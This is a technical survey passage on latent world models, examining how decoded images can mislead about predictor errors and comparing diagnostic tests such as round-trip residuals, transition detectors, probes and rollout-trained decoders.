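An edit can also produce the expected result through a part of the network that real inputs never use, which Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call a hidden pathway in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They found that several common editing methods push internal vectors away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it, as the two-weight decoder does when w2 = 0.

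In one of their examples, a unit computes h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 and outputs 0 if the result is negative. Class A has the vectors (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), for which the sum is 0. Class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), for which the sum is negative, so the unit outputs 0 for both classes. To turn a B into an A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The vector (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit outputs 0.5. The network now classifies the result as A, but only because of a unit that no real example of A activates. Similarly, a decoder could draw the object a researcher hoped to see only because the edit activated a unit that real examples of that object don't.

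Measuring the edited vector's distance from natural ones may not detect this. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which successful edits depended on those pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural vector identified those edits with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than chance, as the edits were, if anything, closer to natural vectors.

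Edits found by optimisation were especially prone to this. With the kinds of pathway that are easiest to detect, 81 to 100 per cent of one optimised method's successes on that task depended mainly on the planted units. A planner exploits a predictor's faults in a similar way, and there too the distance to the training data did not help. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits relied on units outside their normal range. The experiment therefore does not show that hidden pathways are common, and it included no world models or image decoders.

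### Swapped and interpolated latents

When a latent has separate numbers for the agent and the rest of the scene, as CF-JEPA's does, researchers can try to combine the agent from one picture with the background from another. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates eventually leaves the natural set unless that set is a box aligned with the axes, which means the parts can vary independently. For example, in a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at 1.41 from the centre.

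In Push-T, the agent and the block never occupy the same place. If a swap between latents puts the agent inside the block, no real picture shows what the decoder should draw, so we learn only how the decoder combines the two parts. A swap that puts the agent in an empty corner is more informative, because if the agent appears there and the block stays exactly as it was, the decoder can process the two parts separately.

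Interpolation has a similar problem, because the decoder and the predictor can use the same latent differently. Suppose an encoder represents a block's angle by its cosine and sine, so 0 degrees is (1, 0) and 90 degrees is (0, 1). The midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), which lies inside the circle of encoded latents. A decoder that uses only the vector's direction draws a sharp block at 45 degrees, but a predictor that uses only the cosine treats the same latent as a block at 60 degrees.

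*Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) tests planning with interpolated latents. The researchers trained a network to predict the action from two consecutive latents, which it did almost perfectly for real transitions (R² of 0.993). They then drew a straight line from the start latent to the goal latent and used the network to predict actions from points along it, but planning this way worked poorly. They conclude that the hard part is constructing a valid path, although the network may also have predicted the wrong actions for latents unlike its training data. Either way, a smooth decoded sequence between two states does not show that an agent could travel between them.

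### When an edited picture is evidence

The strongest evidence comes from comparing the edited picture with a simulator's picture of the same change, as Brodjian and colleagues did. The edited disc should move to its new place, and the other disc should stay where it was. If random edits of the same size do not produce the same change, the decoder's output depends on the direction of the edit. If a rollout from the edited latent also continues correctly, the predictor uses that direction too. It also helps if the decoder was fitted only to encoded latents, because a decoder trained on edited ones could have learned to draw the desired result.

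A plausible picture without these controls is weak evidence, because the decoder may produce an image of a familiar room whatever the edit did to the latent.

### Approving a plan by watching it

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) had users rate trajectories synthesised by a learned model and used the ratings to train a reward function. Judging a decoded plan before a robot moves is harder, because the planner has already searched for a plan whose ending looks right.

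On Wall without replanning, only 39 per cent of CEM's final plans worked. The predicted cost hardly distinguished failed plans from successful ones, so the decoded endings of both may look equally good. If they do, a reviewer who approves every plan that appears to reach the goal would approve mostly failures. A longer search would bring the predicted endings closer to the goal while making the plans worse.

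The frames in between can be more useful, because a viewer can easily spot an agent passing through a solid wall. But a viewer cannot see that an action is twice as large as the pictured movement requires, which was the fault on Wall. Displaying the planned actions beside the actions read back from the latents would expose that mismatch, though the viewer would still need to know how large a mismatch is normal.

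The last frame may also show a moment that the robot never reaches by following the plan, because many controllers plan H steps ahead, execute the first K and then plan again. Vesessook and Yang found in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML 2026) that judging plans by the state at step H can therefore misdiagnose a model. Scoring the state at step K instead repaired performance on Push-T and TwoRoom. A reviewer should likewise look at the predicted state at step K, the last one the robot reaches before replanning.

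Better scoring was not enough on a harder version of TwoRoom with a deceptive route, where planning with the best score based on latent distance or estimated value succeeded in 26.5 per cent of trials. A system that chose waypoints and used a separate local controller to reach them succeeded in 78.8 to 92.7 per cent, so the representation was usable. A reviewer could not have told from good reconstructions that the planner was failing.

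If the planner replaces each rejected plan until the reviewer accepts one, it is in effect optimising for the reviewer's approval. Plans can then pass because the decoder draws them too favourably, even if the predictor is right about them. The same can happen if software scores the decoded images and picks the best. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) addresses a version of this risk by pairing imagined videos with real executions of the same actions from the same starting state, and using the pairs to audit the rewards predicted from the videos.

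The harm done by approving a bad plan depends on whether the robot can recover. On Wall, CEM solved 88 per cent of the problems when it stopped each search after ten iterations and could make a second plan, so a failed first plan often did little harm. But a second plan cannot undo a dropped glass. For actions like this, running the plan in a separate simulator gives evidence that does not depend on the predictor or the decoder.

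## Which tests tell a decoder's error from a predictor's error?

After a robot carries out a plan, a researcher can compare the decoded prediction with the camera's recording. Any difference may come from the predictor, the decoder or both, so the comparison needs a control.

### Three rows of pictures

*LePlanner* includes such a control in its figures, which have the same three rows as the V-JEPA 2-AC figure: the actual frames o at the top, their reconstructions D(E(o)) in the middle, and the decoded rollout D(ẑ) of the controller's plan at the bottom. The researchers attribute any difference between the top two rows to the decoder, and the remaining difference between the bottom two to the predictor.

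The TwoRooms decoder reconstructs held-out frames almost exactly (54.8 decibels), and its squared error is 324 times smaller than the average-image baseline's. The Push-T decoder is blurrier, and its squared error on fresh frames is only 3.7 times smaller than the baseline's. On test frames drawn from the same store as the training frames, it is 7.1 times smaller, probably because many of those frames are nearly identical to a training frame.

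In the TwoRooms figure, the middle row matches the top row throughout. The bottom row differs from both after the first block of five actions, when the imagined agent stops at the dividing wall while the real one goes through the doorway. The appendix's main text describes the opposite error, in which the predictor moves the agent through walls. In the Push-T figure, the imagined block stays close to the real one and the error grows slowly.

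As with V-JEPA 2-AC, blaming the predictor for the difference between the middle and bottom rows assumes that the decoder is as accurate on imagined latents as on encoded ones. To see why, write z = E(o) and let D* be a hypothetical perfect decoder, which always draws the state that a latent represents. Then

D(ẑ) − D(z) = [D*(ẑ) − D*(z)] + [D(ẑ) − D*(ẑ)] − [D(z) − D*(z)].

The first bracket is the predictor's error, expressed in pixels. The middle bracket is the decoder's error on the imagined latent, which none of the three rows measures. The last bracket is the decoder's error on the encoded latent, which the top two rows show. A score of 54.8 decibels means the last bracket is negligible, but the middle one could still be large.

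Suppose the true pixel has brightness 0.4, the predictor outputs (0.4, 3), and the two-weight decoder has w2 = 0.5. The three rows then show 0.4, 0.4 and 1.9. A viewer would conclude that the predictor made the scene far too bright, although its brightness coordinate is exactly right. In *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, the two models' decoders were unequally accurate at the same latent distance, but both were accurate early in a rollout, while the latents were still close to encoded ones. The assumption is therefore safest for the first few steps.

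LePlanner's figures also include the mean squared difference between each predicted latent and the encoded one, which does not involve the decoder. In TwoRooms this difference rises from 0.101 in the first block to 1.85 or more in later blocks, and in Push-T it rises from 0.009 to 0.074 over five blocks. These numbers support the researchers' conclusion better than the pictures do, but the later TwoRooms blocks were incomplete and padded, so their values are not strictly comparable with the first.

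*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) uses the same control with pixel errors instead of pictures. Encoding and decoding recorded frames gave a mean squared error of 0.00014 to 0.00043, while rollouts from world models built on the same autoencoders gave 0.011 to 0.034. The paper concludes that autoencoding alone does not explain the rollout error. To explain the whole gap, the decoder's error would have to be at least 25 times larger on imagined latents than on encoded ones. That seems unlikely for most rollouts, but the control does not rule it out.

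A second control in the paper gives the models actions from a different clip. On familiar scenes, this roughly doubled the pixel error in one experiment and raised it by 62 to 77 per cent in another. The decoder was the same with either set of actions, so the predicted latents must depend on the actions.

Good reconstructions do not guarantee good rollouts. *Rethinking Video Autoencoders for Interactive World Models* (2026) ranks autoencoders by how well they reconstruct video and by how realistic one-step rollouts look when a world model uses their latents. The two rankings agreed fairly well in robot manipulation (rank correlation 0.76) but tended to disagree in driving (−0.39) and indoor navigation (−0.35). Wan 2.2 reconstructed video best, but the world model using its latents ranked fifth of twelve in robot manipulation and last in indoor navigation. Its latents may be harder to predict,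 or its decoder may be less accurate on predicted latents, and the rankings cannot show which.

Comparing two world models by their decoded images is also difficult because they usually have different decoders. *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (2026) shows decoded rollouts from an autoencoder and a JEPA. The autoencoder's decoder was trained together with its encoder, while the JEPA's decoder was trained for 100 epochs after its encoder was finished. The autoencoder's rollouts kept much more visual detail, but the JEPA's were more accurate in some examples. The researchers caution that the difference in decoder training confounds both observations.

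### Comparing latents without a decoder

The simplest way to remove the decoder from the comparison is to encode the real frame and measure how far the imagined latent is from the result. The raw distance is hard to interpret, since a distance of 1 may be tiny in one latent space and enormous in another. Researchers therefore often divide by a baseline. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) uses the error of a prediction that nothing moves, so the ratio is

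‖ẑ_k − z_k‖ / ‖z_0 − z_k‖,

where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than assuming a frozen scene. On recorded clips, with the recorded actions, the ratio was 0.066 after 5 environment steps, 0.090 after 25, 0.152 after 50 and 0.189 after 75. The paper concludes that the predictor is not what limits long-horizon planning with this model.

The result is strong evidence that the predictor follows recorded actions well. But a planner chooses its own actions and tends to find ones for which the predictor is wrong. The ratio also averages over all the numbers in the latent, so it could be low even if the latent had lost a small object, provided most of the change in the scene came from something else.

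The latent error and the pictures are more informative together. If an imagined latent is very close to the encoded one but decodes to a very different picture, the decoder probably caused the difference. If the latents are far apart, the predictor is inaccurate, but the decoder may also have added an error.

### Decoding a latent and encoding it again

The tests so far need a recording of what happened, which does not exist when a person reviews a plan before the robot moves. The round-trip residual needs only the encoder and decoder:

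‖ẑ − E(D(ẑ))‖.

Suppose the encoder is E(o) = (o, 0) and the decoder is D(z) = z1. The latent (0.4, 3) decodes to a pixel of brightness 0.4, which the encoder maps to (0.4, 0). The residual is 3, so the test flags the latent even though its decoded pixel looks normal. Now suppose the true latent is (0.4, 0) and the predictor outputs (0.9, 0). This decodes to 0.9, which the encoder maps back to (0.9, 0), so the residual is zero. The test misses the error because (0.9, 0) is a valid latent for another state.

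The residual between ẑ and E(D(ẑ)) can't be smaller than the distance from ẑ to the nearest latent the encoder can produce, because E(D(ẑ)) is itself an output of the encoder. A latent far from everything the encoder can produce therefore has a large residual, however good the decoder is.

The guarantee covers everything the encoder could produce from any image, which may be more than the encoded set. In the example, (1.9, 0) has a residual of zero because the encoder would accept a pixel of brightness 1.9, even though no camera image contains one.

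A large residual can also come from a poor decoder. If D(z) = 0.8·z1, the familiar latent (0.9, 0) decodes to 0.72 and re-encodes as (0.72, 0), a residual of 0.18. Researchers therefore need to know the usual residual for encoded latents before they can say whether an imagined latent's residual is unusual.

In *SelfLift*, Wen, Yan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for an image generator. They wanted to speed it up by generating a small picture first and then switching to full size, but enlarging the latent directly tended to cause ghosting and distorted shapes. To find out why, they shrank 1,000 images of 1024 × 1024 pixels to half that width and height and encoded them. They then made a full-size latent from each small one in two ways. One was to copy each cell into a larger grid, and the other was to decode the latent, enlarge the picture and encode it again. For every full-size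 latent, they computed the mean squared change after one round trip of decoding and encoding.

| Latent | Mean squared change | Relative to real images |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded from the original full-size image | 0.019 | 1 |
| Decoded, enlarged as a picture and re-encoded | 0.027 | 1.43 |
| Enlarged directly | 0.359 | 18.93 |

The residual distinguished the directly enlarged latents from the other two kinds on all 1,000 images. It can therefore detect latents that an encoder doesn't normally produce, and large residuals accompanied visible faults in the pictures. But enlarging a latent by copying is a crude change, and a predictor's errors may be much subtler.

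A latent can also have a small residual and still lack fine detail. The re-encoded latents passed the test almost as well as real ones, but Wen and colleagues found that the pictures decoded from them were smoother, because a small image does not contain the fine detail of the original.

### Residuals across 200 tasks

Hansen and Wang (2026) used the residual on a much larger scale in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking figures, mazes and arcade games, and kept ten tasks out of the initial training. Their world model has 350 million parameters and follows the Dreamer 4 recipe. Its tokenizer compresses each frame into a latent of 4,096 numbers, and its dynamics model generates each latent from random noise in a few steps.

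They use "hallucination" for output that looks plausible but does not match reality, and they describe three kinds:

- **Perceptual hallucination** occurs in the tokenizer, before any prediction. Given a maze that was not in the training data, the tokenizer may put the agent and goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze it was trained on.
- **Action-marginalised hallucination** occurs when the predicted latent hardly depends on the action, so the model generates a likely video instead of the consequences of the action.
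- **Scene-diverging hallucination** is an impossible event during a rollout, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

In the maze example, the residual detects the decoder's error but misses the encoder's. If the encoder keeps the new layout but the decoder draws an old one, the picture re-encodes as the old maze and the residual is large. If the encoder instead maps the new maze to the latent of an old one, the decoder draws the old maze correctly and the residual is near zero. Comparing the original image with its reconstruction reveals both errors.

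Hansen and Wang computed three quantities to predict where a rollout will go wrong. The first is the round-trip residual of the predicted latent. The second, flow instability, measures how much the dynamics model's estimate of the clean latent changes as it removes the noise. The third, inter-seed variance, measures how much the predicted latent varies when the model starts from different noise with the same past and action. The last two do not use the decoder. Inter-seed variance resembles ensemble disagreement, which stayed low in Berger and colleagues' rollouts while the error grew, so inter-seed variance may also miss a rollout that has settled into a familiar but wrong state.

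All three quantities are larger when more is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divided each by m, the typical change in the latent per step for that task.

They tested these measures on 9,000 held-out clips of 24 frames from the 200 training tasks. For each clip, they calculated the rollout's gain as the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the decoded rollout minus that of a baseline that repeats the last frame. Each measure had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the gain, so larger values went with worse rollouts.

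Part of this correlation may come from dividing by m. Suppose the model's typical pixel error is 0.02 and the raw residual is 0.5 on each of two tasks. Little moves in the first task, so repeating the last frame gives an error of 0.01 and the model's gain is −6 decibels. The second has a lot of movement, so repeating the last frame gives an error of 0.1 and the gain is +14 decibels. If m is 0.1 on the first task and 1 on the second, the normalised residuals are 5 and 0.5. The task with the larger normalised residual has the worse gain, although the model is equally accurate on both.

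Hansen and Wang tested how well their three quantities identify tasks where the rollout does no better than the repeated frame. The round-trip residual had an AUROC of 0.919, flow instability 0.939 and inter-seed variance 0.934, but scene motion alone had 0.927. The residual was better than scene motion at identifying tasks where the model ignores the actions (0.887 against 0.803). Hansen and Wang count the agreement between their three quantities as evidence that each measures something real, but the shared divisor m weakens that evidence.

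Within each of four tasks, Hansen and Wang also plotted the residual against the position of the agent or main object. It was highest at positions that were rare in the training data.

### Training one component at a time

A correlation cannot show whether the tokenizer or the dynamics model caused an error. Hansen and Wang's experiment on the ten new tasks comes closer to showing this. They collected 50 episodes per task with random actions and continued training on those episodes, updating either the dynamics model alone or both components. The table gives the results on the new tasks, with those from before this training in the first row.

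| Components trained on the new data | Reconstruction quality (dB) | Rollout gain over a repeated frame (dB) | Normalised round-trip residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.21 | −12.52 | 3.77 |
| Dynamics model | 17.21 | −11.29 | 4.17 |
| Tokenizer and dynamics model | 35.81 | +2.66 | 1.20 |

Training the dynamics model alone improved the rollouts by 1.2 decibels. Training the tokenizer as well improved them by another 14, so most of the visible error on the new tasks came from the tokenizer. A three-row figure would lead to the same conclusion, because the reconstructions were already poor at 17.21 decibels, which means a typical pixel error of about 14 per cent of the brightness range.

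The experiment cannot show how good the dynamics model was, because a rollout can hardly look better than the tokenizer's reconstructions. Even a perfect predictor would have scored little better on this measure. A test on the latents shows that the dynamics model learned something. Hansen and Wang divided its prediction error with shuffled actions by its error with the correct actions, and this ratio rose from 1.29 to 1.73 when they trained the dynamics model alone.

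Over the same training, the residual rose from 3.77 to 4.17, although the predictions had improved. One possible reason is that the dynamics model became better at predicting the latents that the frozen tokenizer assigns to the new scenes, but even those latents change when they are decoded and re-encoded. In that case, the residual mostly reflects the tokenizer's error.

Hansen and Wang rebalanced the training data so that every task appeared equally often. On the familiar tasks, doing this for the tokenizer alone improved the rollouts by 0.42 decibels and lowered the residual by 0.07. Doing it for the dynamics model alone helped more, improving the rollouts by 0.68 decibels and lowering the residual by 0.16. Since both changes lowered the residual, a high residual is a reason to look for a fault but doesn't identify which component has it.

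The new-task experiment never updates the tokenizer alone, and the tokenizer contains both the encoder and the decoder, so the results do not show which of the two failed. The images were not unusually hard to compress, since Wan 2.1 VAE, a public tokenizer trained on much more varied data, reconstructed them at 36.62 decibels without further training.

The 15-decibel improvement in the rollouts' image quality also did not bring a comparable improvement in planning. On the new tasks, the model scored 0.276 before the extra training and 0.228 after both components had trained on the random-action data. Random actions scored 0.118. The drop may be noise, since there were only three episodes per task.

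The choice of data affected planning more. When Hansen and Wang collected 50 episodes per task by seeking out situations with a high residual, the score rose to 0.325, compared with 0.362 for data from expert policies or human players. They conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. The results fit that view for these simulated tasks, but Hansen and Wang leave open whether the finding holds for much larger models or real robots.

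### Checking whether a transition is possible

*MEND* checks a predicted latent without decoding it. Its detector is a network that learns from real transitions, pairs of encoded latents from consecutive moments. During training, the researchers add random noise of a known size σ to the later latent, and the network learns to estimate the direction back towards the original, given the earlier latent. For small σ, the length of its output for a predicted latent is approximately

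d/σ²,

where d is the distance to the nearest latent that the agent could reach in one step. With σ = 0.1, a prediction 0.02 away from a reachable latent gives 2, and one 0.2 away gives 20. The detector flags predictions with a large value. It needs no labels that mark predictions as right or wrong.

MEND's detector had AUROCs of 0.80 in a task with a wall and 0.69 in a maze, as reported earlier, while a simpler detector that fits a single Gaussian to valid latents had 0.65 and 0.63. MEND's detector also gives a value for each patch of the image, and in the maze these values located the erroneous patches well (average precision of 0.87, where chance is 0.50). A person looking at a decoded rollout could use high values to identify patches to distrust, even if the picture looks clean.

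An alarm from this detector points to the predictor, since no decoder is involved. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that the predictor is right, because a prediction that represents a different reachable state also has a small d. In a rollout, the earlier latent is itself imagined, so if an error has already put the agent in the wrong room, a normal step within that room may look valid.

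The researchers also tried inferring the action from the two latents, much like the check Tian and colleagues added to a planner, but this did no better than chance (0.49). They suggest this is because the predictor receives the action, so even its wrong predictions tend to agree with that action.

*Round-Trip Consistency* (2026) describes another check on the predictor, using a model that can run forwards and backwards in time. The model predicts several steps ahead from a known start, then runs backwards from its last prediction. The distance between the recovered start and the real one serves as a warning of prediction error. In plasma simulations, this distance tracked the rollout error. In videos of faces, the method tended to detect faces that became unnatural.

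Running the model backwards from a predicted state can catch a valid but wrong state if the run leads to a different starting state. It can miss the error if the model makes the same mistake in both directions. For example, a model that underestimates the effect of a push by half might turn the Push-T block by 20 degrees instead of 40, then turn it back by 20 when run backwards, returning the block exactly to where it began.

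### Reading the state with a second network

A small network called a probe can read a physical quantity, such as the block's angle, from the latent without decoding an image. *LeWorldModel* (2026), the paper that introduced LeWM, trains probes on encoded latents. In TwoRoom, LeWM planned less well than PLDM, a rival model, although probes recovered the agent's position from its latents at least as accurately. The researchers infer that LeWM's latents hold the state equally well and that the planning gap has another source, such as the dynamics model or the planner. Probes on encoded latents can rule out missing information, but they do not test the predictor.

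*StarWM* (2026) applies probes to imagined latents. The researchers trained the probes on 500 episodes of random actions and tested them on another 200. From each encoded state in the test set, they ran the model forward for 15 steps with random actions and applied the probes at every step. They knew the rules of the simulated environment, so they could calculate the correct answers from the starting state and the actions.

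Like a decoder, a probe trained on encoded latents may misread an unfamiliar latent. Using both can help, because their errors are likely to differ. Suppose the decoder draws z1, the probe computes z1 + 0.1·z2, and z2 is 0 in every encoded latent, so both are exact on those latents. For the predicted latent (0.4, 3), the decoder draws 0.4 and the probe gives 0.7, so at least one of them misreads the latent. For (0.9, 0), both give 0.9. If the true value is 0.4, the predictor has produced the wrong latent.

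The rollouts of Berger and colleagues, in which pictures and decoded body positions agreed with each other but not with the simulator, are probably an example of this.

### Which test catches which error

The table sorts the tests by three kinds of error: a tokenizer or decoder that reconstructs even real frames badly, imagined latents that lie outside the encoded set, and imagined latents that lie inside it but represent the wrong state.

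| Test | What it needs | Bad pictures of real frames | Latent outside the encoded set | Wrong latent inside the encoded set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual frame against its reconstruction | Real frames | Yes | No | No |
| Reconstruction against imagined frame | A recording of the outcome | No | Only if the picture changes, and the cause stays unclear | Yes, if the error is visible |
| Imagined latent against encoded latent | A recording of the outcome | No | Yes | Yes |
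| Round-trip residual | Encoder, decoder and a baseline from real frames | Often | Yes, if the encoder cannot produce the latent | No |
| MEND's detector | Recorded transitions | No | Usually | Only if the state is unreachable in one step |
| Forward and backward prediction | A model that runs both ways | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| State probe on imagined latents | The true state | No | Unreliable alone, better beside a decoder | Yes, for the quantities it reads |
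| Training one component at a time | New data and further training | Yes, on average over a task | Not separately | Not separately |

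## Does training the decoder on rollouts make its pictures more reliable?

A decoder trained only on encoded latents has not been trained on the imagined latents it later has to render. The obvious remedy is to roll the predictor forward during training, decode the predicted latents, and penalise the difference between each decoded picture and the frame recorded at the same time step.

The PlaNet paper, *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), describes training the decoder on rollouts under the name observation overshooting. It credits the idea to earlier work by Brandon Amos and colleagues, and sets it aside because it typically takes too much computation for images. The extra computation comes from the number of predictions. PlaNet trained on sequences of 50 frames, so predicting each frame from every earlier one gives 49 + 48 + … +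 1 = 1,225 imagined latents to decode, about 25 times as many as the 50 latents the decoder handles anyway.

The PlaNet paper also proposes latent overshooting, an alternative to training the decoder on rollouts that takes less compute because it decodes no extra images. The model predicts the state d steps ahead, for every d up to some maximum, and the loss penalises the divergence between that prediction and the posterior that the encoder computes from the real image. For predictions of more than one step, the gradient doesn't reach the posteriors, so the predictions move towards the posteriors and not the other way round. Several of the paper's models improved with this loss, but the final PlaNet agent did not need it. Latent overshooting trains only the predictor, so the decoder still learns from posterior states.

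### Decoding one rollout per sequence

Rishi Shah and Rishav Shrestha took up the idea again in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*. They roll the model out once per training sequence, from its first frame, so each step of the rollout costs one extra run of the decoder. Their loss term is

L_RDR = (1/K)·(‖D(ẑ_1) − o_1‖² + … + ‖D(ẑ_K) − o_K‖²),

with K = 128 steps. They add it, with a weight λ of 0.3, to four more usual terms: the error of reconstructed frames, the error of one-step latent predictions, the error of the pictures decoded from those one-step predictions, and the distance between the latents of the long rollout and the encoded ones. Their baseline is the same model with λ = 0. The baseline decoder therefore already learns from predictions one step away from an observation, but from none further ahead.

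The fourth term already requires the rollout, so adding the new term raised the number of decoder runs by only 40 per cent and the training time by 5 to 10 per cent. The decoder is a small network that outputs 64 numbers. A decoder for camera images would account for a larger share of the total computation.

The method was tested on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which is chaotic and used to describe unstable flame fronts. Each observation is the solution at 64 points in space, and the latent has 32 numbers. A numerical solver supplies the true future. The score is valid prediction time, which is how long the decoded rollout runs before its error, divided by the normal variation of the solution, exceeds 0.5. On this scale, always predicting the average solution would give an error of about 1.

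The new term raised valid prediction time from 3.87 to 6.97 time units. Both models have 193,568 parameters, and both figures are averages over three training runs with random seeds not used to choose the settings. Valid prediction time improved in all ten configurations that Shah and Shrestha had planned in advance, by factors of 1.71 to 2.50.

The baseline was not much better than a forecast in which nothing changes, which lasts 2.4 time units. A predictor of similar size that works directly on the 64 numbers, with no latent, lasted 7.00 time units when trained on its own rollouts. Decoding the rollout thus brought the latent model level with a model that doesn't need a decoder.

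Chaos explains little of the error at this range, so most of it must come from the networks. Small errors in this system grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 23 time units, so over 7 time units the equation itself magnifies an error by a factor of only about 1.35.

### How much of the gain comes from the decoder

The gradient of L_RDR reaches the decoder, the predictor and the encoder, so all three could have improved. Shah and Shrestha say their experiments do not show how much each contributed to the gain. But one of their variants gives a partial answer.

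In that variant the model has two decoders of the same shape. One learns from the usual loss terms and the other only from L_RDR, so the usual decoder never trains on a latent more than one step from an observation. When only the usual decoder rendered the rollouts, valid prediction time was 6.13 time units, compared with 3.87 for the baseline, and it was higher than the baseline in all ten configurations. A decoder that never trained on long rollouts therefore achieved about three quarters of the improvement from 3.87 to 6.97, and that part must have come from the encoder and predictor.

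A second method blends the two decoders' outputs, shifting gradually from the usual decoder to the rollout decoder over 200 steps. This raised the score from 6.13 to 6.47 time units, with gains of 0.07 to 0.64 across the ten configurations. The comparison understates what the rollout decoder could do, because at 6.47 time units it supplies only about a third of the blend. Shah and Shrestha do not report a score for the rollout decoder alone.

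A single decoder trained on both kinds of latent did better than the blend of two decoders in seven of the ten configurations, even though the blend has about a quarter more parameters. Extra capacity therefore can't explain the gain from rollout training. Separate decoders clearly helped when the latent had 128 numbers and the decoder was linear, raising the score from 0.43 to 0.90. But a forecast of no change scores 2.4, so neither model was useful.

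The imagined latents also improved. After 3.9 time units, the imagined latent was 0.39 from the true one in the baseline and 0.33 with the new term, on a scale where two unrelated states are 1 apart. When both models' latents were 0.3 from the true ones, the decoded error was 0.38 for the baseline and 0.28 for the rollout-trained model. Shah and Shrestha conclude that the decoder itself decodes off-distribution latents more accurately.

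That conclusion may be right, but the measurement doesn't establish it. Each model has its own encoder, so a latent distance of 0.3 need not correspond to the same change in the solution for both models. The distance also doesn't show whether the latents left the encoded set. Shah and Shrestha describe its levelling off near 1 as drifting far off the distribution of encoded latents, but a rollout that stayed in the encoded set and came to represent an unrelated state would also be at distance 1. Measuring the distance to the nearest encoded latent, or the round-trip residual, would separate the two cases.

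Fading the picture towards the average can't account for the drop in error from 0.38 to 0.28, although a decoder trained with squared error on uncertain targets can lower its error this way. If a decoded solution has the right amount of variation and a correlation ρ with the truth, its normalised error is √(2(1 − ρ)). Multiplying its deviations from the average by ρ lowers this to √(1 − ρ²). For an error of 0.38, ρ is about 0.93, and fading reduces the error only to 0.37. The reduction is much larger for nearly useless predictions.

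### Wider latents and control tasks

The two-weight decoder suggests that wider latents should cause more trouble, because training on encoded latents leaves more of their directions unconstrained. The width experiment in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* fits this. The table gives valid prediction times from a shorter training run.

| Numbers in the latent | Baseline | With the rollout decoded | Average ratio |
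|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.00 | 4.20 | 1.41 |
| 24 | 2.77 | 4.73 | 1.71 |
| 32 | 2.60 | 5.90 | 2.30 |
| 48 | 2.27 | 5.67 | 2.50 |

The baseline gets worse with each increase in latent width, while the rollout-trained model improves up to 32. Only four widths were tested, and the predictor's width changed along with the latent's. At a width of 48, the baseline is worse than a forecast of no change, which inflates the last ratio. Shah and Shrestha present the pattern as descriptive, and it could also arise because wide latents are harder to predict.

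The benefits for control were smaller. On two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, the team planned with ensembles of ten models and compared returns over 20 paired episodes. With 10, 25 and 50 per cent of the training data, the rollout-trained models led on the pendulum by 396, 1,072 and 745 points. But every model made the same number of passes through its data, so those trained on less data also had fewer optimiser steps, as few as 60 instead of 960. When every model had 960 steps, the leads became −18, +13 and +3 points, and on the cart task the baseline was ahead at two of the three data sizes.

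Decoding the rollout therefore helped these models reach useful control sooner, but made little difference once both had trained fully. It did make them less sensitive to a planner that resets the predictor's memory at each step, which never happened in training. Switching to a planner that kept the memory raised the baseline's pendulum return by 9.0 points and that of the model trained with rollout decoding by 1.8, and the two then performed almost equally.

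### The same loss in a simulator of fluid equations

Researchers who build fast approximations to physical simulators had tried rollout decoding earlier. In *Rollout-LaSDI*, Stephany and Choi (2025) compress a solution on 2,601 grid points to a latent of five numbers and model its motion with a linear equation, dz/dt = Az + b. Each physical setting, such as a particular viscosity, has its own A and b. The usual loss only enforces the equation approximately at each moment, which resembles teacher forcing.

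Their additional loss starts from an encoded frame, integrates the latent equation to a random later time, decodes the final latent, and compares the picture with the solver's solution. The maximum time starts near zero and grows during training, so the model learns short predictions before long ones. The team tested 121 combinations of viscosity and starting pattern on the two-dimensional Burgers equation, a simplified model of fluid flow. The extra loss cut the largest relative error to about a third and the median error to about half, with either regular or irregular time steps.

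Each condition has only one trained model, so the variation between training runs is unknown. As in the chaotic system, the loss trains every part of the model at once, so the result cannot be credited to the decoder. *Higher-Order LaSDI* (2025) extends the method to equations with several time derivatives.

### Noise in place of rollouts

Training the decoder on rollouts requires a predictor to generate them. The Dreamer 4 recipe finishes the tokenizer before there is a predictor. Adding noise to the encoded latents is an alternative that doesn't need one.

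In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) generate images using a frozen vision encoder such as DINOv2, a decoder trained to turn its features back into pixels, and a second network that learns to generate new features from noise. The generated features contain small errors, which are absent from training if the decoder sees only the exact features of real images. A VAE's decoder tolerates such errors better because each latent it trains on is a random draw around the encoder's estimate. Zheng and colleagues therefore add noise to the features while training their decoder.

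The two-weight decoder shows what noise does. Its encoded latents are (s, 0), where s is the brightness of a pixel. Add independent noise with standard deviation σ to both numbers, and the expected loss at brightness s becomes

(w1 − 1)²·s² + σ²·(w1² + w2²).

The w2 term now has a single minimum at w2 = 0, so training with noise moves w2 to 0, whereas clean training left it at its initial value. The decoder therefore learns to ignore the direction that no image uses. The noise also makes the decoder slightly less accurate. If brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and σ is 0.1, the best w1 is 0.97, so a white pixel comes out at 0.97. The off-distribution latent (0.4, 3), which a decoder with w2 = 0.5 drew at 1.9, now comes out at 0.39.

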